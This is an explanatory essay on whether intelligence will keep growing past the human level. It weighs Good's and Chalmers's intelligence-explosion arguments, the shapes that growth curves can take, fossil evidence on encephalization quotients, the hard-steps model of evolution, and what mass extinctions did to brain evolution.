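# Will intelligence keep growing past the human level unless something stops it?

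## What exactly is the claim that intelligence will keep growing?

Some writers argue that intelligence has been growing on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, from the first simple nervous systems to the human brain, and that it will keep growing in machines, past the human level, unless something stops it. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the power of intelligence to grow exponentially until it can change the destiny of the universe.

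Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a system that performs about as well as people on most intellectual tasks. The choice of people matters, because a machine that equals the average person may still fall well short of the best experts. Superintelligence means a system far beyond the most capable human in nearly all intellectual tasks.

In steps, the argument from the history of life runs as follows:

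1. Intelligence on Earth has grown over hundreds of millions of years.
2. Catastrophes, including the one that killed the dinosaurs, did not end that growth.
3. Nothing about the human level makes it a natural place to stop.
4. Therefore intelligence will grow past the human level unless a stronger force stops it.

The conclusion does not follow logically from the other steps. Natural selection shaped animal brains, but engineers build AI, and we can infer little about growth under one cause from a long record of growth under another. Anyone who makes the argument therefore also needs a reason to expect growth through engineering to continue.

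The neuroscientist Sam Harris offers such a reason in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), a TED talk with more than six million views. His argument does not rely on fossils. He assumes that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are not near the peak of intelligence. He thinks improvement will continue because intelligence is so valuable. People want to cure Alzheimer's disease and understand their economies, so they will build better machines if they can. A cause that operates today is a better basis for a forecast than an ancient trend.

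People who argue this way often treat three different claims as one: that intelligence *can* pass the human level, that it *will*, and that it *must*. The first is about what is possible. The second is a forecast, and it requires that people (or machines) have the means and the wish for long enough to make it happen. The third rules out every other outcome. Step 3, if true, supports only the first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, presents Harris's three assumptions as all that anyone needs to accept the "inevitability" of superintelligent AI. Yet Harris (2015) had written in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* that better computers will come "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way".

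### Good's explosion and Chalmers's three premises

Most of the academic debate starts from an argument in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which does not mention evolution. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", he wrote, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good goes from "could" to "unquestionably would" in a single sentence, and he doesn't give enough support for that step there. A machine able to design its successor might lack the chips or the permission to build it, or might not be inclined to.

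Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made the missing condition explicit. A philosopher, he began by separating three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

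1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long. The time frames are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which was cautious compared with Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The premises can also fail separately. The step to AI+ depends on whether engineers reach AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. The step to AI++ depends on a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

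Evolution plays a modest role in Chalmers's paper. He reasons that if a process without foresight produced human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it too, and faster. This is an argument about what engineers can do, so it would be unaffected if the fossil record showed no trend toward greater intelligence.

### When "unless something stops it" says nothing

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back. Others are motivational. People might lose interest in building such machines, or decide that superintelligence would be bad and block the research.

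He defines a defeater narrowly to keep the conclusion from being trivial. If anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, and the same is true of a human colony on Neptune. The argument from the history of life risks the same problem. If its defenders treat every halt in growth as proof that a stronger force was at work, no observation could count against them.

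Philosophers of science know this problem from rules that hold only "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) presents it as a dilemma. If "birds can fly" allows no exceptions, it is false. If it means that birds can fly when nothing interferes, it may mean only that birds can fly except when they cannot. The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed that anyone who uses such a rule must explain each exception by some interfering factor, and must have evidence for that factor besides the exception itself. By this standard, if AI progress stalled for ten years, a defender of the growth claim could not simply infer that something had stopped it. They would need separate evidence of a cause, such as a treaty or records of a power shortage.

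This remedy is too lenient. John Earman and John Roberts showed that it allows the absurd law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, scientists can find an independent explanation in what it is made of. Similarly, any stall in AI will have some discoverable explanation. That explanation could be that the methods of improvement have been exhausted, and it would be odd to count that as interference.

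The claim therefore has to specify which causes of a halt are consistent with it. It can allow for a halt caused by a counterforce, which is an event, shortage or decision that acts on growth from outside and slows or stops it. But a halt near the human level would refute the claim if the cause were a built-in limit, meaning a ceiling or diminishing return that belongs to the growing thing or to the method of improving it. Chalmers draws almost the same distinction. If intelligent systems turn out to lack the capacity to make better ones, he counts one of his premises as false rather than calling this a defeater, his rough equivalent of a counterforce.

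Chalmers concedes that resource limits could fall on either side of the line, and he thinks this matters little for his purposes. It matters more for the "unless" claim. A blockade that cuts off the supply of chips is plainly a counterforce. But if each further gain took ten times as much electricity as the one before, the eventual power shortage would be a symptom of diminishing returns.

Harris's version of the claim is too strong rather than trivial. He suggests that nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid could stop progress for good, and concludes that only something that destroyed civilisation as we know it could do this. But a lasting ban would stop progress without destroying civilisation, and Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters such as this are the most likely kind.

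### Is growth like a moving body?

Talk of a "stronger force" gets much of its appeal from physics. By Newton's first law, a moving body needs no engine to keep its speed and direction, which change only when a force acts on it. If intelligence grew that way, the burden of proof would fall on anyone who expected the growth to end.

The best case for the comparison comes from ecology. In *Does population ecology have general laws?*, Turchin (2001) treats exponential growth as a close counterpart of inertia. A population grows or declines exponentially as long as the environment its members experience stays constant. Both laws describe what a system does when nothing disturbs it, and nobody can observe either one in pure form for long. Turchin argues that such laws are not trivial, because a different law could have held. If mice sprang from dirty laundry, as people once believed, a small population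 would grow by a fixed number each day instead of a fixed percentage.

Turchin's law supports the idea of endless growth less than one might expect. It also covers decline, so a population with more deaths than births shrinks with the same "inertia". The law assumes a constant environment, which includes a steady supply of food and space, and these are causes of growth. If that supply is cut, births fall until they no longer exceed deaths, and growth ends without anything pushing against it.

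Unlike a coasting body, which uses nothing up by moving, a growing population also changes its own conditions through crowding, hunger and disease, so Turchin adds self-limitation as a second principle. According to *Population Regulation*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, a few bacteria growing at a constant rate of 50 per day would cover the Earth a foot deep in 36 hours. *Ecology is not rocket science* argues that exponential growth depends on so many other things being equal that it is a poor candidate for a law of ecology.

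Evolutionary theory has a closer analogue of inertia, the zero-force evolutionary law of Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon. As *Towards a Research Programme Aiming at Causes and Consequences of Reticulate Evolution* restates it, diversity and complexity increase on average in the absence of natural selection, other forces and constraints. Complexity here depends on the number of kinds of parts and the differences among them, and an animal can gain new kinds of parts without becoming more intelligent. Another proposed law, in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, is closer to a claim about ability because it concerns functional information, roughly a measure of how few of a system's possible arrangements perform some function well. But under this law selection causes the increase, so the law gives no reason to expect one without selection.

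AI progress is more like the growth of the bacteria than the motion of the coasting body. It needs researchers, chips, electricity, data and people willing to pay for them. If investors withdrew, progress would slow without any opposing force. A more defensible version of the claim is that intelligence will grow for as long as the causes of its growth persist and keep having the same effect. The forecaster then has to show that the causes will last.

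### Shapes of growth

Growth that never stops may still never reach a given level. A machine that closed half of the remaining gap to human performance every year would improve forever without matching it. So Harris is not quite right to dismiss the rate of progress on the grounds that any progress will get us there if we keep going. The shape of the growth matters as well as whether it continues, and three shapes come up often.

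Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate. Logistic growth starts out almost exponentially and then flattens at a ceiling. Singular growth speeds up so sharply that it would reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates singular growth with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers improve the computers they themselves run on. Their first doubling of computing speed takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

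The table compares the three shapes for a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles in the first two years.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, with a ceiling of 10 | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.6 | no finite value |
| 8 | 16 | 7.4 | – |
| 16 | 256 | 9.9 | – |

After three years the exponential and logistic columns differ by less than most real measurements could detect, but after sixteen they differ by a factor of about 26. Early growth is therefore weak evidence about which curve a quantity is following. Logistic growth could still carry AI well past the human level before it stopped; the logistic quantity here levels off at ten times its starting value. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, as the one in the last column does. They expect the model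 to stop fitting before then.

### What "exponential intelligence" depends on

All three shapes require a scale with meaningful units, and intelligence has no agreed scale. Ord's example is chess. Players' Elo ratings are a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in the odds of winning, so whether their progress looks steady or explosive depends on the measure. On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gained 100 points a year on a fixed opponent would go from even odds to ten to one in four years, a hundred to one in eight and a thousand to one in twelve.

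Whether growth looks infinite can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord imagines engineers who track a system's average time between mistakes and see it shoot up without limit, while the share of its answers that are right only reaches 100 per cent. Chalmers accepts a version of this point. He says that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails, so he restricts himself to measures that fit our intuitive sense of what "far more intelligent" means.

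The claim that machines will pass the human level depends less on the scale used to measure intelligence than the claim that their intelligence will grow exponentially. Passing the human level only requires machines to rank above humans, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that ranking, though it can change whether the growth is exponential.

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, denies that minds can be ranked by intelligence at all. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, and that no one can place a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on a single scale. A squirrel remembers where it has put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. On this view, the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly adds that designers always face trade-offs, so no single machine will do everything better than we do. He also asks what evidence we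 have that humans are not already at the maximum.

Kelly's claim that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, and not its performance, has dated. Since he wrote, the research group METR has measured AI models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord notes that this measure has grown exponentially or perhaps faster, though he warns that it covers a fairly narrow range of computer work.

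The objection to a single ladder holds up better, but there are two good replies. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a Princeton CITP blog post answering Kelly, gives one of them, using the example of playing centre field in baseball. The position takes several separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the post's author because they beat him at all of them. Similarly, a machine that beat people on every dimension of intelligence would be more intelligent however the dimensions were combined. Machines may overtake us one skill at a time, with no single date when they pass the human level.

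Chalmers replies that his argument can do without the notion of intelligence. It needs only some capacity, which he labels G, such that systems with more of G are at least proportionately better at making systems with G. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, and that machine can build a better programmer in turn, then G will explode unless something prevents it. Any other ability that rises along with G will explode too. Kelly's point still raises the question of which abilities rise with G. Chalmers suggests that the capacity to do science is perhaps more plausibly linked to a self-amplifying capacity than the capacity to be happy is, but he leaves open how strong such links are.

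The reply works for machines because they may come to build their successors. It does little to support the first step of the argument from the history of life, since no fish or ape ever designed a more intelligent descendant. That step needs a quantity that biologists can compare across very different animals and over hundreds of millions of years. Fossils don't preserve programming ability or memory for acorns, but a skull shows roughly how big the animal's brain was.

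## Has animal intelligence grown exponentially over the history of life?

Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because big animals need big brains just to run their bodies. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. The palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison, who measured the brains of fossil animals, dealt with this by introducing the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain one would expect in an animal of its size:

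EQ = actual brain mass ÷ expected brain mass

Biologists get the expected value by fitting a line through the brain and body masses of many species, usually mammals. An EQ of 1 means that the brain has the expected mass for the animal's size, and an EQ of 2 means that it has twice that mass. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) gives humans an EQ of about 8 and birds about 0.8.

An animal's EQ depends on the line used to predict its brain size from its body size. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, compared 4,679 animal species and found that the usual straight line (on logarithmic scales) predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms for an animal of that size. This gives the whale an EQ of 7.8 ÷ 12, or 0.65, which is well below average. But they also found that the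 true relationship is curved, because brain size rises more slowly with body size among large animals. Their curve predicts a brain of about 7 kilograms, which gives the whale an EQ of 1.1, slightly above average.

EQ tracks intelligence only loosely. *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) cites studies in which relative brain size correlates with tool use, social life, innovation and problem-solving across very different animals, and calls such measures imperfect but informative. There are clear exceptions, such as California sea lions, which are highly intelligent but have small brains for their size. According to Clemson University's *Clemson researcher and team believe intelligence not based on brain size*, the likely reason is that their bodies grew over time, perhaps as a defence against predators, while their brains did not. Dolphins' bodies generally shrank as their brains grew. A change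 in EQ can therefore reflect a change in body size as much as a change in brain size. Biologists also have no comparable figure for octopuses and other intelligent invertebrates.

No one knows how much more intelligent an animal becomes when its EQ doubles. So even if EQ, and therefore relative brain size, has grown exponentially, intelligence may have grown faster or more slowly.

### Russell's straight line

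The best-known evidence for exponential growth comes from a 1983 study by the palaeontologist Dale Russell. He took the animal with the highest known encephalization quotient (EQ) at each date over about 540 million years and plotted the logarithm of its EQ against time. Growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line on such a plot, and Russell's points fell close to one.

Astronomers who hoped to find intelligent life elsewhere welcomed Russell's work. Frank Drake, who had carried out the first radio search for alien civilisations, discussed an earlier stage of it in *Space Travel and Life Beyond the Earth* (1981). He compared evolution to a cork on the ocean, which waves push left and right but a hidden current carries in one direction in the long run. He wrote that the anatomy and fortunes of animals had varied like the waves, while intelligence had "marched ahead like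 a well-trained army".

Russell's own figures at the time showed a change in the growth rate about 230 million years ago. He calculated that if the earlier rate had continued, animals would have reached the human level 60 million years ago. The long series also changes rate around the time the dinosaurs died out.

A nearly straight line of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks. Each point is a record, and a series of records tends to climb whatever the cause. Successive record holders are also often related, so the points are not independent. The series also leaves out nearly all animals. Average relative brain size took about 45 million years to double in mammals, on the figures Russell used, and about two million in hominids, the human family.

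Our own ancestors' EQ did not double at a steady rate either. Lineweaver puts the EQ of the last common ancestor of humans and birds, about 310 million years ago, at less than 0.1, and that of the last common ancestor of humans and dolphins, about 85 million years ago, at about 0.2. If the first figure was only just below 0.1, a single doubling took some 225 million years. Going from 0.2 to the human EQ of 8 took more than five doublings in 85 million years, or one every 16 million years, so growth in our line sped up a great deal. Russell's series can be closer to a steady exponential because it switches to another lineage whenever a new record holder appears.

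### A push upwards or a random spread?

Drake's hidden current is what palaeontologists call a driven trend, in which something, usually natural selection, pushes most lineages upwards. The alternative is a passive trend, in which lineages change at random but start near a lower limit. An animal can't have less than no brain, so lineages that start near that limit have much more room to move up than down. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained the rise of complexity in general as a passive trend.

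Russell's series is flawed because it follows only the record holder. If Drake's cork were one of thousands dropped beside a harbour wall, waves would spread them out even with no current, and the farthest cork would get farther away over time. Someone who watched only that cork would probably infer a current.

Daniel McShea, one of the two proponents of the zero-force law, proposed ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart. One is to look at the minimum, which should rise if there is a push on all lineages. It has not risen, since sponges have no nerve cells and are still common. The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar point in a debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan, which Lineweaver recounts. When Sagan argued that it is better to be smart than stupid, Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants had not become smart. Sagan replied that some of these simple organisms were our ancestors,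 and so had become smart after all. Lineweaver sides with Mayr, who meant the lineages that stayed microbial, and bacteria have had about three billion years to evolve high intelligence.

Random spread can do more than one might guess. Suppose that the logarithm of EQ in each lineage drifts up or down with no preference for either. The typical distance from the start then grows with the square root of time, so a lineage needs four times as long to get twice as far. The record holder is farther out than the typical lineage, by an amount that depends weakly on the number of lineages. Among ten thousand independent lineages it will be about four standard deviations above the start, and among a million about five. In symbols, the record gain is roughly

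σ√(2t ln N)

where σ is the size of the random changes, t is the time elapsed and N is the number of lineages. If N stays fixed, the record rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and Russell's plot should bend over. But if the number of lineages grows exponentially, ln N is proportional to t, and so is the record gain. The plot is then a straight line.

Exponential growth in the number of lineages could therefore produce an exponential rise in the highest EQ without any push towards intelligence. Russell noticed that his trends ran parallel to the growing diversity of life, and Mussini argues that diversity has grown exponentially and that the range of animal minds widened as a result. Palaeontologists disagree about whether diversity has grown that steadily.

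*Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame* (Bogonovich, 2011) presents a quantitative method for testing random spread, there called the diffusion hypothesis. The result of any such test depends on its assumptions, since larger random steps or more lineages produce a higher maximum. Human EQ is also an awkward value to test against, because only a species with something like human intelligence would plot EQ over time. Any such plot must therefore end at a high value, even if intelligence never gets that high on most planets with animals.

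A more direct test is to look at all the branches of the evolutionary tree instead of the record holders. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) used data on 1,504 mammals to estimate how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch, and added up the changes leading to each species. If most of the change was upwards, species with more total change should have larger brains for their body size, whereas if increases and decreases were equally common, they should not.

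For mammals as a whole, they found a clear upward trend in relative brain size. When they let the trend differ between orders, only primates, carnivores and rodents showed one. It was strongest in primates, where brain mass increased along more than 80 per cent of branches and body mass along fewer than 65 per cent. Along the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the mammalian background rate. In bats it changed at well under half the background rate, possibly because of the demands of flight.

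Evolution has favoured larger brains in some mammals, and in primates it has done so for more than 55 million years. But that is only about a tenth of the period Russell covered, and most orders of mammals did not share the trend. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency towards larger brains in all animals.

### The South American exception

South America was cut off from other large landmasses for much of the past 60 million years, and its native hoofed mammals evolved apart from those of the northern continents. Jerison found that relative brain size increased among northern herbivores and the carnivores that hunted them, but South American herbivores showed no comparable rise for roughly 40 million years. Native mammals in Australia, which was also isolated, showed little increase either. This suggests that brains don't tend to grow wherever animals live.

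Jerison's explanation was an arms race. Cleverer predators catch the less clever prey, so the prey that survive to breed are cleverer on average, which favours still cleverer predators. South America had no carnivores like those in the north during this period. Its predators included large flightless birds and relatives of the marsupials, and on this account they put less pressure on the herbivores to become more intelligent.

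The palaeontologist Leonard Radinsky, who also studied the brains of fossil mammals, disputed the arms race. Another proposal is that isolation itself was the cause, because few new species arrived to compete with the residents. South America had both the unusual predators and the isolation, so its fossils can't easily separate the two explanations. EQ is also hard to measure in extinct animals, because researchers must estimate body mass from bones, and if they overestimate it, the animal will seem less encephalized than it was.

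On either explanation, South American brains lacked a cause of growth, whether clever predators or a stream of new competitors, rather than being held back by something. This fits the comparison with a population, which stops growing when its food supply is cut, better than the one with a moving body.

### Would evolution produce human-like intelligence again?

Lineweaver, an astrophysicist, argues that a trend in brain size does not lead reliably to minds like ours. He criticizes a plot by Jerison of relative brain size in vertebrates over the past 200 million years, but several of his objections also apply to Russell's series. He calls the view he rejects the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the film in which apes take the place humans have vacated.

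Lineweaver first objects that people chose to measure EQ because humans have the highest EQ. Every species is extreme in some feature, and that feature will nearly always seem to follow a trend when traced through the species' ancestors. Lineweaver illustrates this with a "nasalization quotient", the ratio of nose length to body length. It rose greatly among the ancestors of living elephants, but nobody thinks that evolution in general favours long noses. The objection applies less directly to Russell, who followed the record holder in any lineage. But he too chose a feature whose record belongs to a living species. If he had plotted the weight of the heaviest land animal, the peak would have come in the age of the dinosaurs.

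Jerison's plot also gave some single species, such as humans, their own line, while other lines represented thousands of species. Lineweaver argues that if every species had its own line, some lines would rise, some would fall and the vast majority would stay level.

The most serious reply to him is that large brains evolved several times. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has collected many cases of convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight, and both marsupials and placental mammals produced sabre-toothed predators. Conway Morris thinks, based on such cases, that human-like intelligence is a likely outcome of evolution.

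The evidence for convergence on large brains has grown since Lineweaver wrote. The monkeys of the Americas separated from those of Africa and Asia more than 36 million years ago, when their ancestors' relative brain sizes were close to average. According to Mussini, both groups have since produced species with more than three times the average. In whales, a more distant group, EQ rose from about 0.47 in their last common ancestor with hippos to about 1.4 in the ancestor of modern whales by about 35 million years ago. Dolphins now have EQs of 4 to 5, higher than those of any primate except humans. (Lineweaver gives dolphins about 8, another sign of how much EQs vary between sources.) Crows and parrots also combine high intelligence with social life and tool use.

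Lineweaver answers that such cases are less independent than they seem. The animals that evolved eyes separately did so over about 500 million years, after sharing ancestors for about 3,500 million years. They inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and much of the same genetic machinery. Likewise, dolphins and humans evolved larger brains separately, but from a brain that their common ancestor already had. *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals* gives some support to both sides, because the changes it describes happened several times, but in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that all mammals inherited.

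This answer works better for alien life than for life on Earth. Organisms on another planet would not share our genes, so convergence among mammals is weak evidence about them. But the argument from the history of life concerns growth on Earth, where animals do share genes, and those shared genes may be what makes large brains easy to evolve here.

It is harder to show that large brains lead to anything like human achievement. Lineweaver's test of human-like intelligence is whether a species can build a radio telescope, because astronomers could detect one. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years but have not built one. But an animal that lives under water and has no hands may have little use for such technology, however intelligent it is.

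Mussini accepts that the last step has happened only once. Human technology depends on cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps the improvements of the one before and adds to them. Cumulative culture requires general intelligence, social life, tool use and some ability to pass on behaviour. These have appeared together in several lineages, and Mussini finds that they all arose within the past 102 million years, less than a fifth of the period in Russell's plot. He concludes that the chance of a technological species has been rising, and that humans are unlikely to be the last one on Earth. A rising chance is plausible, since more lineages now have the prerequisites. His claim that humans are unlikely to be the last is much less certain, because nobody knows how often a clever, social, tool-using animal goes on to develop cumulative culture, and only one known lineage has done so.

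### The dispute over hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the path to human intelligence included at least one step so unlikely that on most planets it would never happen. He started from the coincidence that humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's life of about 10 billion years. The evolution of brains has little to do with the burning of stars, so there's no obvious reason for the two timescales to be so close.

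Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On most planets, then, intelligence would not evolve before the star died, and on the few where it did, it would tend to evolve late. We must live on one of those few planets because we could not have evolved on the others. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain histories produce observers.

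Carter's model also gives a rough count of the hard steps. If there are *n* of them, the habitable time left after the last one should be about the total habitable time divided by *n* + 1. The total is about 5.2 billion years, and about one billion of those remain before the brightening Sun makes the Earth unfit for complex life, so *n* is about four.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimated how unlikely four evolutionary steps were: the origin of life, of cells with a nucleus, of sexual reproduction, and of human intelligence and language. Because nobody knows the expected waiting time for any of these, they started with a very wide range, from a bacterium's division time to ten billion billion years, and gave equal weight to each order of magnitude. They then adjusted the weights to fit the dates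 in the fossil record, taking into account that observers exist only where every step succeeded.

In the four-step version of their model, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found a more than 99.9 per cent probability that waiting times are long enough to give intelligent life less than a one in a hundred chance of evolving while the Earth is habitable. Part of this result comes from their starting assumptions, which gave that outcome an 82 per cent probability before they added any fossil dates. The dates can rule out very short waiting times but not very long ones, because any intelligent life that did evolve would see the same history whether the waiting times were long or very long. The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit they chose for waiting times, as they acknowledge. They argue that a much lower limit would claim more knowledge than anyone has. In a three-step version,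 they would have to lower the limit to about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that intelligent life had a better than one in ten chance of evolving.

Evidence that a step had happened twice would rule out extremely long waiting times for that step. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that some steps may have happened more than once without leaving a trace. Small groups of organisms often die out, and after a billion years no fossils of them may remain. Mills and colleagues also point out that the first lineage to succeed can prevent others from following, by taking the available resources or by changing the environment. This might have happened with human intelligence. Neanderthals and other human relatives may have been close to us in ability, and modern humans may have helped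 drive them extinct, though this is debated.

Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to conditions on Earth. Complex animals need a lot of oxygen, and for most of the Earth's history the air held too little. If each step came fairly soon after conditions allowed it, no step had to be improbable, and the timing depended on slow changes to the planet's surface. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

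Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last two transitions could not begin until there was enough oxygen and, for intelligence, vertebrates on land. The chance of intelligent life rose, but more than 60 per cent of the weight still fell on odds of less than one in a trillion. Again, this is partly because short waits on one planet can't rule out that we were extremely lucky. The self-indication assumption, a different way of reasoning from our own existence, gives more weight to hypotheses on which there are more observers. It reverses their result, but they note that it also makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain before any astronomical evidence is considered.

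*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, which defends Carter's model, mentions another possibility, a long chain of innovations that each take time but lead predictably to the next. Such a chain would make intelligence slow to evolve but not unlikely. Mussini gives less weight to the environment than Mills and colleagues do. He thinks the main limit on intelligence since animals became common has been the supply of new kinds of animals.

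This dispute matters because the argument from the history of life treats past growth as evidence of a dependable tendency. If Carter is right, we would find a rise to human intelligence in our past however unlikely it was, because otherwise nobody would be here to ask about it. If Mills and colleagues are right, the rise was much more dependable, but only on a planet whose surface kept changing in the right way. A large enough change in the wrong direction could have delayed or ended it.

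## What have global catastrophes done to the growth of intelligence?

Five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years each wiped out more than 75 per cent of species, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*. Dale Russell's plot of the highest EQ at each date shows no clear fall at any of them. According to a University of Arizona course page, brain growth has been slow but steady, and mass extinctions did not significantly interrupt it. At the extinction 66 million years ago, which killed every dinosaur except the birds, the highest EQ kept rising, though at a different rate.

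This is the best evidence for the second step of the argument from the history of life, that catastrophes did not end the growth. But a plot of record holders can miss damage. Neighbouring points can lie millions of years apart, so brains could have shrunk and recovered in between. The record can also stay high if one large-brained lineage survives while most others disappear. To find out what a catastrophe did to brains in general, palaeontologists have to compare many animals from before and after it.

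### What the asteroid did

The extinction that killed the dinosaurs is the best documented of the five. An asteroid nine or ten kilometres across struck what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Most researchers think the asteroid was the main cause of the extinction, though huge volcanic eruptions were also occurring in India at about the same time.

*Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* (Kaiho and Oshima, 2017) attributes most of the killing to soot. On their account, the impact burned organic matter in the rock and threw the soot into the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere in about a week, but rain doesn't reach the stratosphere, so the soot there blocked sunlight for years. In their climate model, about 350 million tonnes of stratospheric soot cools the planet's surface by 8 to 10 °C on average, and the land by 10 to 16 °C, and cuts rainfall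 on land by 65 to 80 per cent. Temperature and rainfall then recover over about ten years.

*The end-Cretaceous plant extinction* reviews fossils from North and South America and finds that more than half of the plant species disappeared in each area. Flowering plants then became dominant, and the first highly diverse tropical rainforests appeared.

Kaiho and Oshima also calculated what the same asteroid would have done if it had landed elsewhere. Rocks vary widely in how much organic matter they contain, so the impact would have produced more soot in some places than in others.

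| Organic matter in the rock | Share of the Earth's surface | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Global cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68% | 2–59 | 0–4 °C |
| Medium | 20% | 59–230 | 4–8 °C |
| High | 10% | 230–590 | 8–11 °C |
| Very high | 2% | 590–2,300 | 11 °C or more |

"Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth" assumes that a mass extinction requires cooling of about 8 to 10 °C. The asteroid would have caused that much cooling only if it hit one of the two kinds of rock richest in hydrocarbons, which covered about 13 per cent of the Earth's surface. The Earth turns through 15 degrees of longitude every hour, so an asteroid that arrived a few hours earlier or later would probably have hit other rock and left most of the dinosaurs alive.

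The 13 per cent figure is less certain than it sounds, because it relies on a temperature threshold from earlier work by Kaiho's own group and on soot having done most of the damage. Sulphur from the rock also forms particles that block sunlight, but Kaiho and Oshima assume in their main case that most of these fell out of the air quickly. If the same proportion of these particles as of soot had stayed up, an impact on rock with an ordinary sulphur content could have cooled the planet by as much as 11 °C.

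The asteroid's size mattered as well as where it hit. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that only a narrow range of impactors would have led to humans. A much smaller one might have spared the dinosaurs, and a much larger one might have killed our ancestors too. Human intelligence therefore probably depended partly on luck, though other animals might have evolved intelligence without the same luck.

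### Bodies grew before brains

*Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) found that mammals with larger brains did not do best after the impact, though we might expect them to if intelligence helps animals cope with upheaval. The team studied fossils from the Paleocene (66 to 56 million years ago) and the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago). Well-preserved Paleocene skulls had been very rare, but collectors had recently found new ones in New Mexico and Colorado. The team added 34 new CT scans, 17 from each epoch, to existing data. SABC News reported a full sample of 28 Paleocene and 96 Eocene specimens.

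Bertrand and colleagues compared the species using a version of EQ that also accounts for how they are related. Paleocene mammals scored lower than those that had lived alongside the dinosaurs. Their brains had grown, but more slowly than their bodies. While dinosaurs occupied the roles of large animals, most mammals were between a shrew and a badger in size. After the extinction, mammals evolved to fill those roles.

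Relative brain size rose markedly only in the Eocene, about ten million years after the impact. It rose independently in several groups, including the early relatives of horses, whales, dogs and monkeys. Much of the increase was in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that combines information from the senses and supports more complex thought. Predators gained more than their prey. Bertrand and colleagues think competition drove the change, as ecosystems filled up and animals could no longer succeed just by being big. Many of the older, smaller-brained groups then died out.

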